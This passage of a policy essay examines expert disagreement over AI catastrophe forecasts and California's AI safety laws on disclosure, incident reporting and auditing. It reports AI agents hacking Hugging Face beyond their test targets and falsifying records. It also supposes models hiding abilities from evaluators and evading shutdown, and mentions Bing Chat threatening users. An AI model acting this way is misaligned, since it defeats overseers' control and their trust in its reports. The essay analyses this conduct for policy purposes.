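The gap between Blake and Yael shrinks on average only because both expect evaluators not to find the abilities. If evaluators did find them, the two would be further apart than before. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but a wide gap would remain. An official who pays for such tests hoping that an alarming result will unite the experts may therefore be disappointed, though a result that alarms everyone can still be a good reason to act.

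Arithmetic partly explains why a committed sceptic will always report that no single question is likely to move her much. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, she cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher.

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year up to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. The low scores suggest that a legislature could spend a long time on near-term growth without getting closer to agreement about catastrophe. They do not prove that a topic is irrelevant, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions and some of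 the wording was poor.

### Why the gap stayed open

The two groups disagreed much less about AI's long-run effects than about when they would happen. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

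These thousand-year figures are worth very little as predictions, as several participants said. But they help interpret the sceptics' 0.12%, which a politician could easily mistake for confidence that AI will turn out well. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The groups also started from opposite assumptions about the default outcome. Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while the concerned group tended to think that many things would have to go right for people to survive. If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 25% chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. If survival requires five separate successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of extinction is about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' real estimates. Each step in the second calculation looks reassuring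 on its own, so debating any single step would miss the source of the disagreement.

They also disagreed about what the same event would mean. FRI asked how the likelihood of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said catastrophe would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that very powerful AI existed, and others as a sign that people could control it.

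People were not good at predicting their own reactions either. FRI asked the concerned group about two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median member said these would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median answer was 17%, below their starting point. Perhaps the extra time made them think about how governments would respond. Whatever the reason, the value of a particular crux is only a rough estimate.

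### What has happened since

AI has reached some milestones years earlier than the tournament's participants forecast. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to a set of AI test results that had occurred by September 2025.

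Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the scores do not show that the more worried group is right about 2100. Many of those questions concerned rare events that did not happen or trends that changed slowly, so simple rules of thumb also did well. Combining everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. It is unknown whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over eighty, and Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin finding out.

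Most of the crux questions run until 2030, but one already appears to have an answer. FRI asked whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system had sought power in one of several listed ways, including hacking on its own initiative. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the research model that most of them ran on. On a plain reading, that counts as a yes if the model cost at least $10 million, which seems likely. Someone could object that the agents weren't hacking on their own initiative because they were taking a hacking test, though Hugging Face was not one of the test's targets.

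In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. The event was six times as likely on the concerned group's view, so it is evidence in their favour about how AI behaves in the near term. But it should do little to narrow the groups' disagreement about catastrophe. The median concerned participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if the event happened, and the median sceptic expected to put it at 0.2%.

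The question about METR remains open. OpenAI managed to stop its agents, and METR's August investigation covered what they had done, not whether they could survive and copy themselves in the outside world. The question about compulsory testing is also open, because the American framework of June 2026 is voluntary.

### Opponents who signed the same statement

In April 2025 two widely read essays predicted very different futures. *AI 2027*, by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates its own research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier technologies brought.

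In November 2025, five of the authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would matter to the economy at least about as much as the internet has, but that it might still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029 because rare errors are hard to eliminate. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so safety cannot depend on how developers train their models.

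The forecasters' agreement on policy is more surprising. They wanted governments to keep AI from running critical systems on its own, make developers more open and subject them to independent audits, and build enough expertise to follow the industry. They also wanted to prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without outside monitoring, and to help useful applications spread.

The five had chosen to look for common ground, and none of them represented an AI company or opposed regulation. Their list is also general. Two people can both favour audits and still disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release. Even so, the five agreed on a set of measures without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which FRI's groups never tried to do. Two months earlier they might have seemed unlikely partners, since Narayanan and Kapoor had just explained in *A guide to understanding AI as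 normal technology* why a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find.

The two sides still have cruxes. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The date is usefully specific, but it is less clear who would decide whether an assistant is general enough. Either side could cite an assistant that books most trips correctly but occasionally buys the wrong ticket.

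### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to exercises like FRI's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that putting a number on a guess makes speculation look like measurement. Governments cannot act on every imaginable danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is little policy on alien invasions, for example. Officials therefore need a better reason to act than the concern of some intelligent people.

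An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and an astronomer can work out an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can judge very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance. If that is correct, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each is 1%, the forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but there is still a 37% chance that none will happen and the forecaster's record will look perfect.

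Molly Hickman, who worked on FRI's study and was by then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI's progress, and that probabilities work well alongside scenarios and other tools. She discloses that her employer runs a forecasting business. Her argument is still sound for questions that will be answered in the next few years, but for the chance of catastrophe by 2100, accountability would come too late to be useful.

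Officials who refuse to put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe are still making a judgement about it. An official who rejects a costly safety rule is acting as if the danger is small or the rule would not work. Estimates too unreliable to justify restrictions also can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not put 0.12% or 20% into a cost-benefit formula and act on the result. FRI picked the 22 people behind these figures for their opposing views, so an average would mostly reflect how many FRI had invited from each side. A government could more defensibly ask whether a measure would be worth its cost on both groups' estimates.

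### What a policymaker can do with an unresolved disagreement

FRI's results are a good reason not to pay for another long debate between the same kinds of people. Eight weeks of well-organised argument changed very little, and the participants could already explain each other's views. The money would probably be better spent on tests of the AI abilities that both groups said would alarm them.

The results also show where agreement on policy might be possible. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, and the sceptics' median forecast for that event was 1%. A minister who saw only the gap between the groups' forecasts would not expect such sceptics to support precautions. FRI did not ask the groups which precautions they would accept. A future study should, because legislatures have to decide which precautions to adopt.

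Cruxes are hard to use for planning ahead because a negative result is informative only if the evaluators looked properly. A government could announce now that it will tighten its rules if evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and relax them if they have found no such ability by 2030. But a negative result in 2030 could mean that the ability does not exist, that the models recognised the test and hid the ability, or that a developer never let METR examine the right model.

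People would also have to accept whoever gives the answer. Under FRI's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, or a similar group that FRI picks, would decide which organisations count as similar to METR. That was convenient for a study that Open Philanthropy was funding. A government that wanted sceptics to respect the result would need to agree with both sides on the evaluators, their access and the test before anyone knew the outcome.

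## California: making law while experts disagree

FRI's forecasters could debate for eight weeks and still disagree, but legislators have to vote on the bills before them. Between 2024 and 2026, the legislature of California, home to many of the leading AI companies, passed four important bills on AI safety and auditing while experts still disputed how dangerous the technology was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the other three.

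### The veto of SB 1047

The first bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, summarises SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, with outside auditors checking their work. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency to oversee developers.

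Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected in an open letter to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He complained that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but left open how much evidence would have been enough.

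### How much evidence a law needs

Researchers were having the same argument. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by seventeen researchers including Rishi Bommasani, argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. The seventeen wanted researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and work out when each would be suitable.

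Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 1.5% chance with an AI model. The model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. That is the right figure for deciding whether to restrict the model, because the novice would still have a 1% chance without it.

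The idea of marginal risk is sound but easy to misuse. If a regulator compares each new model with the one before, and each release raises the novice's chances by a tenth, no single release will look alarming, but after ten releases the chances will be 2.6 times what they were. So the comparison needs a fixed starting point. Marginal risk also doesn't help in assessing loss of control, because search engines pose no such risk, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

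Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Asking about marginal risk is useful, but governments may never be able to meet this condition for future models, whose marginal risk is always partly a guess.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered the seventeen authors and others who wanted more evidence first. They argued that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but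 not whether it describes that group's members in subtly different terms. And a clean record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and his co-authors print his words beside the letter about SB 1047 and a 1990 argument against climate policy, and ask readers to guess which is which.

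The two statements are hard to tell apart, but their similarity proves less than it seems to. The US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer the year before the doctor testified, whereas in 2024 there was little evidence of AI causing mass casualties. People can use the same words whether they are ignoring good evidence or there is none to ignore. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the danger turned out to be real, and judging whether waiting is usually a mistake would require counting the false alarms too.

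Casper and colleagues also complained that the article did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice-president at Meta, and another was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who co-founded the start-up World Labs. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the companies. Readers should have known about these ties, though the ties don't show that the argument was wrong.

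### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these can supply the missing evidence.

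They list fifteen goals for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of advanced systems. Developers would document each system's purpose, risks, security, computing use and shutdown procedures, and their plans for reducing the risks. They would also commission independent risk assessments, monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. The remaining goals are to make the documents available, let courts compare a company's paperwork with its rivals', label AI-generated content and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine goals and the United States one.

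The emphasis on documents makes sense because lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the other side in a lawsuit obtains the record. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence to disclose, so the law has to require it to write the dangers down.

The seventeen authors agreed with most of this. They too called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify what regulators should do about them. The remaining disagreement is about costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing a model, when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The seventeen want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt such restrictions. Casper and his co-authors would allow governments to act earlier, but they don't explain when.

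SB 1047 contained both process rules, which required protocols and audits, and a substantive rule, the ban on release. Both groups could therefore have supported much of the bill while disagreeing about the ban. Some measures are harder to classify. A compulsory audit is a process rule, but if it delays a release by three months, the developer will probably consider it highly committal.

It may be more useful to compare what a rule costs with what it would prevent. By the break-even calculation used earlier for a security rule, a reporting law that costs $20 million and prevents 1% of a possible $100 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2%. A ban that costs $10 billion and prevents half the loss is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap rule can be justified with less evidence than an expensive one. The $20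 million is wasted, however, if nobody acts on the reports.

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is probably true for developers, but someone also has to read what they submit. One estimate puts the cost of running the federal government's mandatory cyberattack reporting scheme in the billions of dollars over ten years, which may well be worth it but isn't negligible.

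### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a report on AI policy: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Five of the seventeen authors, including Li and Bommasani, worked on it, and two more reviewed the draft. None of their three critics was an author or a named reviewer. The report's title page gives Li's affiliation as Stanford and does not mention World Labs, the omission the critics had complained about.

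The group did consult widely. It named 24 reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how much to worry about AI. It published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them.

The final version in June summarised the criticisms without attributing them. Some commenters objected to comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Others thought the group had picked examples of successful policy and ignored failures. Some stressed the costs of disclosure, and a few doubted that the state could oversee AI meaningfully. Readers can't tell whether a complaint came from an AI company or a safety advocate, which matters when the complaint is about how trustworthy AI companies are.

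The group called the criticisms valuable and added that it "maintains different views on many" of them. It listed its changes to each chapter but did not explain point by point why it had rejected other criticisms. With only about 60 submissions, it could have published a reply to each one, as the IPCC does, and still kept the names private.

The group's view of evidence ended up fairly close to its critics'. It argued that policy should draw on simulations, history and scientific reasoning as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also concluded from the tobacco story that governments need both disclosure and independent checks. But it still told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. It described pesticide regulation as a success in a short passage that does not mention the dispute over glyphosate.

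The report took no position on any bill. This made it easy for legislators with different plans to claim its support.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was one of those plans. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes it as an effort to carry out the group's recommendations. Three advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. According to the committee, critics argued that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) dates the law to 29 September 2025.

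The law applies to companies that train a model using more computing power than a set threshold, which the July draft put at 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report about it. Large developers, which MultiState (2025) defines as those with revenue of at least $500 million, must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* adds that large developers' reports must summarise their risk assessments and describe any evaluations by outsiders.

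Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation (TFAIA SB 53)* (2025), they send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries could provide valuable evidence, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on a model OpenAI never planned to release. But the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* makes the summaries confidential.

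The law requires developers only to state whether and how they assess and reduce the risks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a later analysis. It does not tell them how to test their models, so a company that does very little testing can comply by admitting it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

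| What the working group favoured | What became law |
|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices and test results | SB 53 requires this of large developers but sets no standard for the tests |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 protects employees |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from the public | SB 53 provides for both |
| Independent evaluation of models | Two laws of 2026 regulate the evaluators, but SB 813 leaves developers free not to hire one |
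| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Absent from SB 813 and from published summaries of the other two laws |
| Thresholds that do not depend on company size, or on computing power alone | SB 53 uses computing power and revenue |

The revenue threshold departs from the group's advice. The group had warned that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Under SB 53, a similar company with little revenue would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a plan for preventing them. The legislature understandably set the threshold to spare start-ups the paperwork.

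Safety advocates have more reason to regret the loss of outside audits. In July 2025 the committee proposed annual audits of large developers from 2030, to check whether they followed their own protocols. AGORA's summary of the enacted law lists no such duty. The protection for outside researchers would also have been easy to add. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that exposes safety flaws, so researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

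### Whether Hugging Face would count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident determines what evidence the state will get, and it became narrower as the bill moved through the legislature.

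The July draft counted any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the enacted version, which requires the loss of control to cause death or bodily injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so that clause would not cover them.

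Another clause might apply, because it covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of the agents did falsify parts of their records. But OpenAI called the incident an outlier, and a company that believes this could conclude that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, while an outside expert could reasonably conclude the opposite. The duty to report therefore depends partly on a question that experts dispute, and the developer answers it first.

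The working group recommended starting with a narrow definition, because regulators in other fields have received so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones. But it also wanted the state to revise the criteria as reports came in. If the definition excludes incidents like this one, the state may not learn that the criteria need changing.

Self-classification has failed before, under an earlier New York law on AI that the working group cites. The law let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not. Even mandatory reporting can work badly when those required to report gain little from it, as studies of how vaccine reactions are reported have found.

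The reports can be very short. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief, plain description. The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send, according to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack. A short description may be enough to start an inquiry, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed more than a thousand transcripts to work out what the agents had been doing.

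So far the law has given the public little evidence that outsiders can check. Until the office publishes its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, the law guarantees the public only what companies publish about themselves. The summary will be anonymised and combined, so it won't help much in a dispute about one product. If it reports four incidents across the industry, readers won't learn which models were involved or whether a fifth went unreported.

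### Auditing the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, said the law enacts one of the main recommendations of the governor's panel.

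Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level and an advanced one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the levels.

Verifiers can take money from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious form of bias, but a company can still choose the verifier it expects to be most lenient, and a verifier may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. The pesticide regulators in the glyphosate dispute also relied on evidence that companies had paid for, but those companies had to submit the required studies.

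Each verifier must report to the state every year on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it does not have to report its findings. A legislator could therefore read every annual report without learning whether any model had failed.

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who conducts audits needed for compliance with state law to register by January 2029. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, though its general rule against conflicts of interest may cover some jobs taken afterwards.

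The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists industry associations among the bill's opponents in 2025. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on an earlier draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature", saying there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She predicted that a register of auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition said at the same hearing that registered auditors could give the public confidence in AI systems, as financial auditors do for company accounts.

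Bennett had a point, because financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules, while many AI tests are new and researchers still argue about what they measure. A certificate from a registered auditor could make a weak test look official. The legislature partly dealt with this by moving the register from 2027 to 2029, a year after the criteria under SB 813 are due. But the delay also means the system may not start until more than four years after the veto, when AI may be very different.

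### What a company's own account can settle

Disclosure can settle some disputes. If a critic claims that a developer never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, the developer's report may show that it did. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees the company break a promise can report a specific violation. But a company can protect itself by promising less in its framework.

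In 2024 an index run by researchers rated 14 major developers on their openness. They scored an average of 47% on disclosing risks, 31% on disclosing what they did about those risks, and 15% on disclosing the effects of their models in use. SB 53 should raise the first two scores, but it is less likely to raise the third because it focuses on catastrophes. A government would learn most about jobs, discrimination and other everyday harms from disclosures of the third kind.

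Disputes over a model's dangers are much harder to settle this way. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave novices no significant help in planning a biological attack, and a critic replies that the test was too easy. To find out who is right, somebody needs the questions, the participants' results and the exact version of the model. The developer may have a good reason to keep the questions secret, since publishing them could help an attacker. In that case, even an honest public report won't settle the dispute.

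The law needs someone both sides trust to see the unpublished material. SB 813's verifiers could do that, but that law does not require a company to publish a bad audit. SB 53 helps a little by making large developers describe outside evaluations of catastrophic risk in their reports on new models. California could also require any company that uses a verifier to publish the verifier's main conclusions, good or bad. Some companies might then avoid audits, but customers and insurers could at least ask them why. They also would not have to wonder whether a company had commissioned several audits and shown them only the best one.

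SB 813 could also bring opponents together. It requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and to report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups will advise on standards, not judge particular models. Still, rival engineers know where each other's tests are weak, and the safety experts have reason to ask about those weaknesses. The law does not require the agency to record where members disagree, but it does not forbid it.
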